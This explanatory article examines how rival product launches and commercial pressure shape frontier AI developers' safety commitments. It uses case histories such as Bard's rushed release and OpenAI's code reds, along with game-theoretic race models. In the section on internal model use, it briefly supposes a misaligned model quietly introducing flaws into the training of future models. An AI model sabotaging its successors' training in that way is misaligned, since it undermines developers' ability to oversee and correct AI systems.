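# How competition shapes AI developers' safety commitments after product launches

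## Launches, commitments and the companies in the race

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models, and most of them have publicly promised to test those models for dangers and to hold back any that they cannot make safe. Keeping these promises takes time, and because the companies compete to sell their models, when one launches a strong product, the others have more to lose by delaying. Histories of this pressure usually start with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. People inside and outside the companies have argued ever since about how much of the promised safety work companies still do after a rival's launch.

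A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Competitive pressure is the loss of users, revenue, investment, staff or influence that such a company expects if it moves more slowly than its rivals. The size of the expected loss depends a good deal on how the company makes money.

### The developers and their money

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells them mostly to businesses. It disclosed its finances in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and third-quarter revenue alone was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) points out that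 80% of first-half revenue was usage-based, and many of the customers have no long-term commitment. Anthropic also has no advertising business to fall back on (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions, charges businesses to use its GPT models and has started selling advertising. It is still private, so its revenue figures come from leaks, and they conflict. In late September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report of $50 billion in annualized revenue at the end of November, about the same as two months before. The lower figure fits better with third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, reported in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third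 Quarter*. A $70 billion annual rate in September would mean that July and August were weaker than an average month in the spring, unless the $70 billion included contracts that had not yet brought in money. On either figure, OpenAI now has less revenue than Anthropic, and it lost $13.5 billion on operations in its latest reported quarter. Insiders blamed the flat autumn revenue largely on a disappointing debut for its newest model, GPT-6.2. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale.

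Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models and is funded by advertising and cloud computing. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) judged in August that Google had caught up with the leaders and then fallen behind again. By December it was back among the three companies with the strongest public models. Microsoft makes its money from software and cloud computing and owns large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chief executive has said he is comfortable with others leading at the frontier, but Siegler observed that Microsoft still has teams that seem to be trying to reach it.

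SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, makes the chatbot Grok but now earns more from its computers than from its models. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX makes over half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. The unit also talked to Microsoft over the summer about a similar lease, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* account in which Musk told staff that the company was falling behind in AI and that earnings per chip mattered more than benchmark scores.

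Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its money from advertising and can treat AI models as a way to improve those products. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer backed by a hedge fund, gives away its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can copy and run the models. It also charges low prices for access through its own servers. Neither company's models were among the very best in December 2026.

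Fried (2026) explained in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, suppliers and competitors. A strong Claude launch therefore takes customers from Gemini but also earns Google money. Launches put the most pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI.

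### From training to release

Developers first pre-train a new model to predict text from an enormous collection of it, then shape its conduct with examples and rewards in post-training. The first safety decision comes before pre-training, because a company that cannot protect the weights of a dangerous model may not want to create them. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defenses against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A month's delay is expensive. One of Anthropic's equipment leases costs about $125.2 billion over five years, or roughly $2 billion a month, and Franzen noted that its infrastructure contracts can require it to pay for capacity it does not use. The chips can serve paying customers during a delay,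 but the next model still arrives a month later.

Testing comes next, though some happens during training. Staff and outside experts measure what the model can do, try to break its safeguards and look for signs of deception. The developer then decides whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are good enough for that level. One such level in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with only a basic technical education. During a delay at this point, a finished product earns nothing while rivals' products improve.

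A company's staff usually start using a model before customers see it. This internal use gets less public attention than a launch and may matter more. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, and the company warned investors that a misaligned model could introduce flaws "into the training of future models," as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company must decide how much access and independence to give a model internally. Restricting the model slows research, so the delay compounds. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do the research behind more capable AI systems, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Outsiders may learn late about a riskier internal model, because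 Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed in public.

Companies release some models only to a limited group of customers or partners. The company has to decide who gets access and how closely to monitor them. It gives up most of the sales, and each partner adds another way for unauthorized users to reach the model. According to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to an outside vendor's systems to reach a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public, on the day the model was announced.

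General release opens the model to anyone who will pay, or to anyone at all. Developers usually publish a system card at the same time, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. Revenue lost to delay is most visible at this stage, because customers who pay by use can switch to another developer the next month. Developers keep making safety decisions after launch, and these also cost money. Fried reported Anthropic's estimate that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. A company can cut off such customers if it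 sells access to its model, but not if it has published the model's weights.

### What counts as a commitment

A safety commitment is a public promise to test, safeguard, delay or withhold a model under stated conditions. These promises take three forms, which differ mainly in what happens to a company that breaks them.

Public pledges are the loosest kind of commitment, because a company that breaks one loses only some of its reputation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to set limits on severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

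A company framework, or frontier safety framework, is a developer's own document that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. A framework is far more specific than a pledge, but the developer can rewrite it, and Anthropic had done so eight times by July 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to do this and had said from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the commitments were firmer. There is also little independent checking. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, welcomed the company's new public risk reports in its assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting. Anthropic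 does commission an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

A company must follow a legal duty even if it changes its mind. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic brings in that much revenue in about eight minutes. The company addresses such laws in compliance documents separate from its best-known framework, so a breach of that framework is not necessarily a breach of the law, or vice versa.

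Commitments can be unilateral or conditional. A unilateral commitment binds a company whatever its rivals do. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, with no exception for when a competitor drops its own. A conditional commitment applies only if rivals act likewise or the company has a sufficient lead. Anthropic makes one about "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or that come with a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise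 lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, a condition that matters most in a close race.

### Rival companies and rival countries

Discussions of an "AI race" mix two kinds of competition. Companies compete for customers, capital and staff, and the leading ones are all American. Governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, compete for military and economic power. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* applied the phrase to both kinds. The same article describes a case that involved only competition between companies, since both suppliers and the customer were American. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude,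 and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

Leaders often use the contest with China to justify speed in the contest between companies. They argue that someone will build very powerful AI, and that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will get there first, which would be worse for everyone's security. OpenAI made a version of this argument to the White House in March 2025, when it pointed to DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from state AI laws.

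The argument may hold for the United States as a whole without showing that any one company has to hurry. If OpenAI held a model back for a month, Anthropic and Google would be the first to gain, and the American lead would stay about the same. The argument has force against a rule that would slow all the leading American companies at once, or when the delay is longer than the American lead over China. It is a much weaker reason for one American company to cut its testing because another has just launched a product.

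Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, rejects the idea that nobody chose the race. He told Axios that the companies had themselves to blame for it because they had stalled meaningful regulation for years. That claim is too sweeping for the stated position of at least one company. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of every relevant frontier developer and that countries harmonize their rules, although companies may not lobby for what they recommend.

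### Words, promises and acts

Much confusion about AI companies comes from mixing up three kinds of evidence: what a leader says (in an interview, for example), what the company has promised in writing (a clause in a framework), and what it then does (a release date). A useful comparison keeps them separate. The written promise needs the closest reading, for its conditions, its exceptions, and who may change it.

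Larkfield is an invented developer. In March its chief executive tells an interviewer that Larkfield will never rush a release. Its framework requires six weeks of biological-risk testing before general release. The chief executive can shorten this if a competitor has already released a comparable model and Larkfield publishes its reasons. On May 4 a rival launches a comparable model. Larkfield finishes training its own the same day and releases it on May 25, after three weeks of tests.

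Larkfield's actions clearly contradicted its chief executive's words. But its promise was weak, and the company broke it only if it did not publish its reasons. If Larkfield had quietly cut the requirement to three weeks on May 20, it would have complied with the framework in force on the day of release, so the dates of revisions matter as much as their contents.

None of that yet shows that the rival's launch was the cause. Showing this would require Larkfield's plans from before May 4, and outsiders rarely see such plans. If an April schedule already set the model's release for May 25, the rival's launch gave Larkfield an excuse for a decision it had already made. If the schedule set the release for June 15, the rival's launch probably shortened testing by three weeks.

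## How a rival's launch puts pressure on a company

A rival's launch first puts pressure on a company through users, who try the new product and tell others about it. Investors then ask whether the company has lost its lead, employees ask their bosses the same thing, and leaders start to fear that the company will become irrelevant. All this can happen before the company loses noticeable revenue, so its leaders are mostly acting on what they expect to happen. The best-documented cases are the launches of ChatGPT in November 2022, DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025. Leaked memos, interviews with staff and executives' later recollections sometimes show what a company had planned before a rival's launch and what it changed afterwards.

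### What waiting cost Google and Anthropic

Google had a chatbot years before ChatGPT. Two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, built a conversational program later named LaMDA, and from about 2020 they pushed Google to let outsiders try it. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that executives turned them down several times, at least once because the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, personally asked the pair to stay but would not promise a public release. They left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.

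Google had business reasons for waiting as well as safety ones. Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users got it to express support for Hitler, and Google's executives worried that a similar embarrassment would hurt their reputation and search advertising. A chatbot that gives one answer also leaves less room for ads than a page of links. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, thought the company had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). On her account, Google's caution was likely to end once a competitor threatened its main business.

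Google lost staff, data and eventually money by waiting. Mark Riedl, who studies machine learning at Georgia Tech, said that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that OpenAI had spent two years collecting feedback from the public to train its models. Engagement at Character rose by more than 30 percent the first time Shazeer used such feedback. In August 2024 Google hired him and De Freitas back as part of a licensing deal with Character that the *Wall Street Journal* put at about $2.7 billion. Meta had released a chatbot, Blenderbot, three months before ChatGPT, but got little credit for its caution. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that Blenderbot was boring because Meta had made it safe.

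Anthropic also had a model that it chose not to release. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. Claude went on sale that month, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It had not wanted to speed up progress by demonstrating a more capable model, and once OpenAI had released something comparable, holding Claude back achieved less. So a rival's launch can weaken the case for waiting even at a company whose leaders are not afraid of losing. Nobody can say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. ChatGPT became the name that most people know, but Anthropic recovered whatever it lost, since it had overtaken OpenAI in revenue by the autumn of 2026.

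### ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview on November 30, 2022, and more than a million people used it in the first five days. At first, Google did not plan to rush out its own models, according to Gizmodo. At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether the company was losing its edge to less cautious startups. CEO Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI division, answered that mistakes could hurt Google more than they would hurt a startup. Dean said the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup," CNBC reported.

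That position lasted a few weeks at most. Before the end of December, Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red." Pichai later said that the phrase was not his, though, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, he did not deny that someone in management had used it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had spent little time at the company since giving up their daily roles in 2019. According to the *Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, they met executives several times and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search, a $149 billion business.

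In January Google proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms, and Meta employees circulated memos asking for faster approvals. Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI. On February 2 Pichai told investors in Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI opportunities were among its biggest priorities for the year, Fortune (2023) reported.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6. The next day Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology built in. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he hoped Google would come out and show that it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

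In Google's promotional video for Bard, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a European telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. On February 8, after Reuters pointed out the mistake, Alphabet's shares fell 7.68%, from $107.64 to a close of $99.37, and the company lost more than $100 billion in market value, according to IOL's *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023). Reuters (2023) also blamed a Google event that failed to dazzle, and wrote that the selloff added to worries about Google losing ground to Microsoft. The astronomy mistake alone hardly explains so large a loss. Investors wanted Google to respond to Microsoft quickly, and they sold its shares because the quick response was poor.

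A Google spokesperson said the error highlighted "the importance of a rigorous testing process," and that the company was starting one that week with outside testers, according to B&T's *Alphabet Loses $144 Billion After Bard AI Blunder*. In early March employees questioned Pichai again, this time about Bard and the demonstration, which Mollman (2023) described as "demoralizing." Google's staff also learned that month that Samsung was considering making Bing the default search engine on its phones, which would have put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk.

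Google opened Bard to the public on March 21, six weeks after the Bing event. Two Google reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to a *New York Times* article that apicciano excerpted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*. 9to5Google relayed a Bloomberg report that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard unready, though she said the decision was not hers alone. Google's leaders faced pressure from staff on both sides and went with those who wanted speed. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, expressed the same urgency in a March email, writing that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later. He expected the first company with a product to win in the long run, and he thought the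 margin might be a few weeks.

It is harder to say how much sooner Bard came out because of ChatGPT. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Pichai recalling in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line," because the product still had a lot of issues. If he was counting from November 2022, that is about when Bard appeared anyway. The change in Google's standards is clearer. In early 2023 Google said there was so much excitement that it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it was not perfect. Its executives had kept LaMDA from the public for more than two years, partly for safety reasons, and then released a chatbot based on it over their own reviewers' objections.

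Schillace's fear now looks exaggerated. Before the end of 2023 Nadella was describing his claims for Bing as "exuberance," as The Decoder reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023), and Google recovered from being late. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still thinks a faster response would have worked. In a December 2025 interview that Silicon Canals covered, he said Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023. But Google began that year in a code red, which suggests it did take OpenAI seriously. Altman was also in a code red of his own at the time of the interview, which gave him reason to believe in fast responses.

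### The forecast in GPT-4's system card

The *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI published when it launched the model in March 2023, discusses "acceleration risk", the danger that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changing features of the launch, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI would sell the model, would affect concrete signs of this risk. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the launch by a further six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than OpenAI had publicized GPT-3 in 2020.

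OpenAI gave no numbers in this passage, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the forecasters expected. It described its approach as experimental and cautioned, based on its recent launches, that quiet publicity may not help much when a product gives the public a new, easy-to-use ability. OpenAI did not name those launches, but ChatGPT, which had spread without much of a campaign, fits the description.

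OpenAI did spend six months on safety research, risk assessment and changes to GPT-4 before the launch, and said that acceleration risk was one of the reasons. It had been preparing the launch since early August 2022 and released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. It did not add the further six months in the forecast, which would have moved the release to September. The publicity was not quiet either. Microsoft revealed on launch day that Bing's chatbot had been running on a version of GPT-4 for five weeks, so the public had first used the model in the product that Nadella hoped would force Google to respond.

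OpenAI had a forecast that delaying GPT-4 would ease the race but, judging by the dates, apparently did not wait the extra time. The decision can still be defended, because the forecasters were estimating only one effect of waiting, and OpenAI also had to consider the benefits of releasing the model and what it could learn from users. But even a company that is worried about racing can decide that its own next launch is worth the acceleration. In the system card, OpenAI also predicted that GPT-4's main effect in other countries would come from raising demand for competitors' products.

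### DeepSeek R1

Less than two years later, one such competitor, DeepSeek, put OpenAI itself under pressure. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and let anyone download it. This time the worry was mostly about price. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's more expensive reasoning models, and investors began to doubt that AI companies would need to keep buying so many chips. Nvidia, the main supplier of those chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27. OpenAI was not publicly traded, but it needed to raise money from investors who had just seen Nvidia's value fall.

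Altman responded in a post that BGR reproduced in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. He called R1 impressive for its price, promised much better models and welcomed the competition. He then wrote, "we will pull up some releases," an unusually direct statement from a chief executive that a rival's launch would change his company's schedule.

It is harder to find a release that OpenAI actually moved. The most obvious candidate, a small reasoning model called o3-mini, seems to have come out more or less on time. Altman had announced on January 17, three days before R1's release, that it would ship in a couple of weeks, and it came out on January 31, eleven days after R1. OpenAI may have moved other products, and the post may also have been meant to reassure investors and users that the company had an answer ready.

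DeepSeek had a clearer effect on OpenAI's secrecy. By February 1, Altman was saying that the company was "on the wrong side of history" and needed a new open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). That August, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first such release since 2019. It had delayed the release in July to run more safety tests, so the pressure changed what the company published but didn't make it rush. In remarks that Fortune (2025) reported in December, Altman said DeepSeek had also prompted an internal code red.

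### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and put it into Search and other products the same day. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, warned his staff to expect "rough vibes," and on December 1 he declared a code red to improve ChatGPT. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that OpenAI put off advertising, a larger shopping service and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI had been counting on these projects to help it break even by 2030. The code red was to last eight weeks and end with a second big product update in late January. None of the delayed projects that reporters named was safety work, so a code red is not in itself a cut in safety, but it does give everyone in the company a reason to finish sooner.

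OpenAI had lost little when Altman wrote the memo. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Google's app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, but that growth came before Gemini 3 was released. Preliminary figures for November showed visits to Gemini's site rising 14.3% to 1.351 billion and visits to ChatGPT falling to just below 6 billion. Gemini 3 was available for less than half of that month. On December 11, Altman sounded calmer in a television interview, which Keegan covered in *Altman: Gemini 3 had less of an impact than we had feared*.

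A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google's models overtook OpenAI's, OpenAI's business of selling developers access to its models would basically be dead. Google might then give Gemini away, the researcher said, and destroy OpenAI's subscription business too. Goldman noted that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion while it burned through cash. Investors would be less willing to provide that money to a company in second place.

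Altman compares a new competitor to a pandemic, because acting early matters far more than acting late. A company that believes this has to respond before it knows whether the threat is serious, and will accept some false alarms. He expects to declare a code red once or twice a year for a long time. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company had declared several already, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Kahn and colleagues add that Anthropic's Claude caused at least one of them.

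OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 23 days after Gemini 3 and less than a month after its own GPT-5.1. Techyes carried a report that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December but moved the launch up because of competitors. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week," and that the model was not a direct response to Gemini 3. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that selected customers had been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI had a working version before the code red.

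Both accounts could be true. OpenAI had been working on GPT-5.2 for months, so it plainly had not built the model in response to Gemini 3. Altman had also written in the code red memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week, so OpenAI had apparently settled on a date before he declared the emergency. But Gemini 3 had been out for almost two weeks by then, which was long enough for OpenAI to move the launch. If the report of an earlier plan is right, competition shortened the schedule by between a few days and about three weeks. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for a later release so that they could improve the model.

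### When a launch does not hurry a rival

In the clearest launch and counter-launch of 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, within the hour. Neither company could have trained its model in response to the other's. As Simo said of GPT-5.2, OpenAI does not turn models around in a week. At such short notice, a company can change the release date, the publicity and the last round of improvements and tests, but it needs a model that is already close to ready. Google took almost four months to release Bard to the public, even though it already had LaMDA.

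The pressure is also weaker on companies that don't depend on model sales for their income, such as Microsoft and SpaceXAI. But a company that does depend on them can still delay its work for safety reasons, as Anthropic did when it postponed pre-training a new model to improve its security.

Governments can also delay a company's response to a rival's launch. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, to selected partners but not to the public. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to respond with a model that anyone could use. But The Information reported that Altman told staff that summer that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners first, because the federal government had asked for a staggered release. Anthropic's launch may well have sped up the work on GPT-5.6, but it did not lead to a quick public release. Altman still wanted one, and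 he described the limited preview as the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. Anthropic had just had its own standoff with the administration, so waiting was less risky for OpenAI than if it had held back alone.

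## When competition lowers safety and when it raises it

After ChatGPT came out, Google released Bard over its reviewers' objections. But Anthropic postponed a training run to improve its security despite the competition. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of races to work out when competition makes developers less careful. These models help identify the facts that matter most, such as how far ahead the leader is and who suffers when an AI system does harm, but they can't predict what a particular company will do.

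### A race to build the first AI

Much of this work builds on a short paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

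A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe. At e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by D. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower lets it win, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower has to choose a safety level just below s − D, which is also its chance of success. The follower therefore does better by undercutting the leader if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. So D/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it.

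For example, suppose D is 0.3 and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can expect 0.4 by letting the leader win and almost 0.5 by undercutting it. The follower undercuts, the leader lowers its own safety slightly to get back in front, and this repeats until the leader reaches 0.6. The follower can then expect 0.3 either way, so it stops. The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. If the follower's capability improves until D is 0.15, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If D is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety without being undercut.

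Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ, and worked out the average risk. When µ is large, skill matters much more than the time a team can save by skipping precautions. With e at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no one's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
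|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 0.5, two teams | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| µ = 0.5, five teams | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| µ = 5, two teams | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| µ = 5, five teams | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Letting teams know everyone's capability, rather than only their own, can make the race safer when µ is low but makes it more dangerous when µ is high.

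### Two companies that can be careful or rush

The teams in this model choose their safety once and face no penalty for cutting it, apart from the risk of disaster. A simpler game makes it easier to see what a penalty would change. Two companies each decide whether to be careful or to rush. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 2, because neither has gained on the other and both have more dangerous products. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful company gets 0. Anyone who rushes also pays a penalty, p, which could come from customers, courts or regulators. Each company's payoffs are then:

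| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 4 − p | 2 − p |

When the penalty p is below 1, each company does best by rushing, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. When p is between 1 and 2, each does best by doing what it expects the other to do. When p is above 2, each does best by being careful, no matter what the other does.

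In that middle range, the outcome depends on how much each company trusts its rival to be careful. Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability q. Its expected payoff is 3q from being careful and (4 − p)q + (2 − p)(1 − q) = 2 + 2q − p from rushing, so being careful is better if q is greater than 2 − p. With a penalty of 1.5, the company has to think its rival is more likely than not to be careful. With a penalty of 1.8, any probability above 20% is enough. With a penalty of 0.5, the company gains by rushing even if it is certain its rival will be careful.

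In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, used a general version of this game to identify five things that help AI companies cooperate on safety. One is trust, and the others correspond to the four payoffs. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from being careful together, lose less from being careful alone, gain less from rushing alone, or do worse when both rush. For example, if the penalty is 1.5, raising the payoff for being careful alone from 0 to 0.25 lowers the trust a company needs from a half to a third.

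They also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot by being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation was that regulators, courts and customers make failures expensive for those companies, which amounts to a high p. They thought all three put less pressure on AI companies, because customers and regulators can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, and there was little law specific to AI in 2019.

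The game probably makes cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a rival that breaks its word. But Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played only once. They also pointed out that trust and distrust can each reinforce themselves, since a company that visibly loses confidence in a rival gives the rival a reason to lose confidence in it.

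*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants took their opponent's previous choices into account and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. That fits Google's behavior in early 2023, although the participants, unlike Google, had no search business to lose.

### When danger slows companies down

AI companies might also restrain themselves for fear of a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Much as with the penalty in the two-company game, there are three cases. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no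 longer stable, and they can settle into "pacing", developing no faster than safety research advances. In between, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The boundaries depend on how fast safety research advances as a share of the firms' top speed (g), how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profits (α) and how strongly its rival's capability lowers them (β). If the risk is expressed as a constant rate, pacing becomes possible when that rate reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being stable when it exceeds (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes restraint easier.

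Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the risk at 0.9, where both firms would prefer to pace. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing throughout, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, and that small loss is enough to make it race. They also assume that the firms know how large the risk is. A chief executive who thinks disaster is unlikely will behave as if the risk were low.

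A greater danger can make firms less careful. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which firms stay exposed to the risk from their technology even after they stop developing it. In this version, firms stop only if they expect further progress to increase the risk. A severe but constant risk prolongs the race, because firms that already expect disaster have less of a future to protect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms that pause can become safe again because safety research eventually catches up with their technology.

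Another model helps explain why company leaders might warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The more firms there are, the larger the share each spends on speed. With enough firms, reaching AGI does them more harm than good on average, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

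The same model complicates the case for limiting firms' computing power. In it, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also make it safer because each firm can devote more to both safety and speed.

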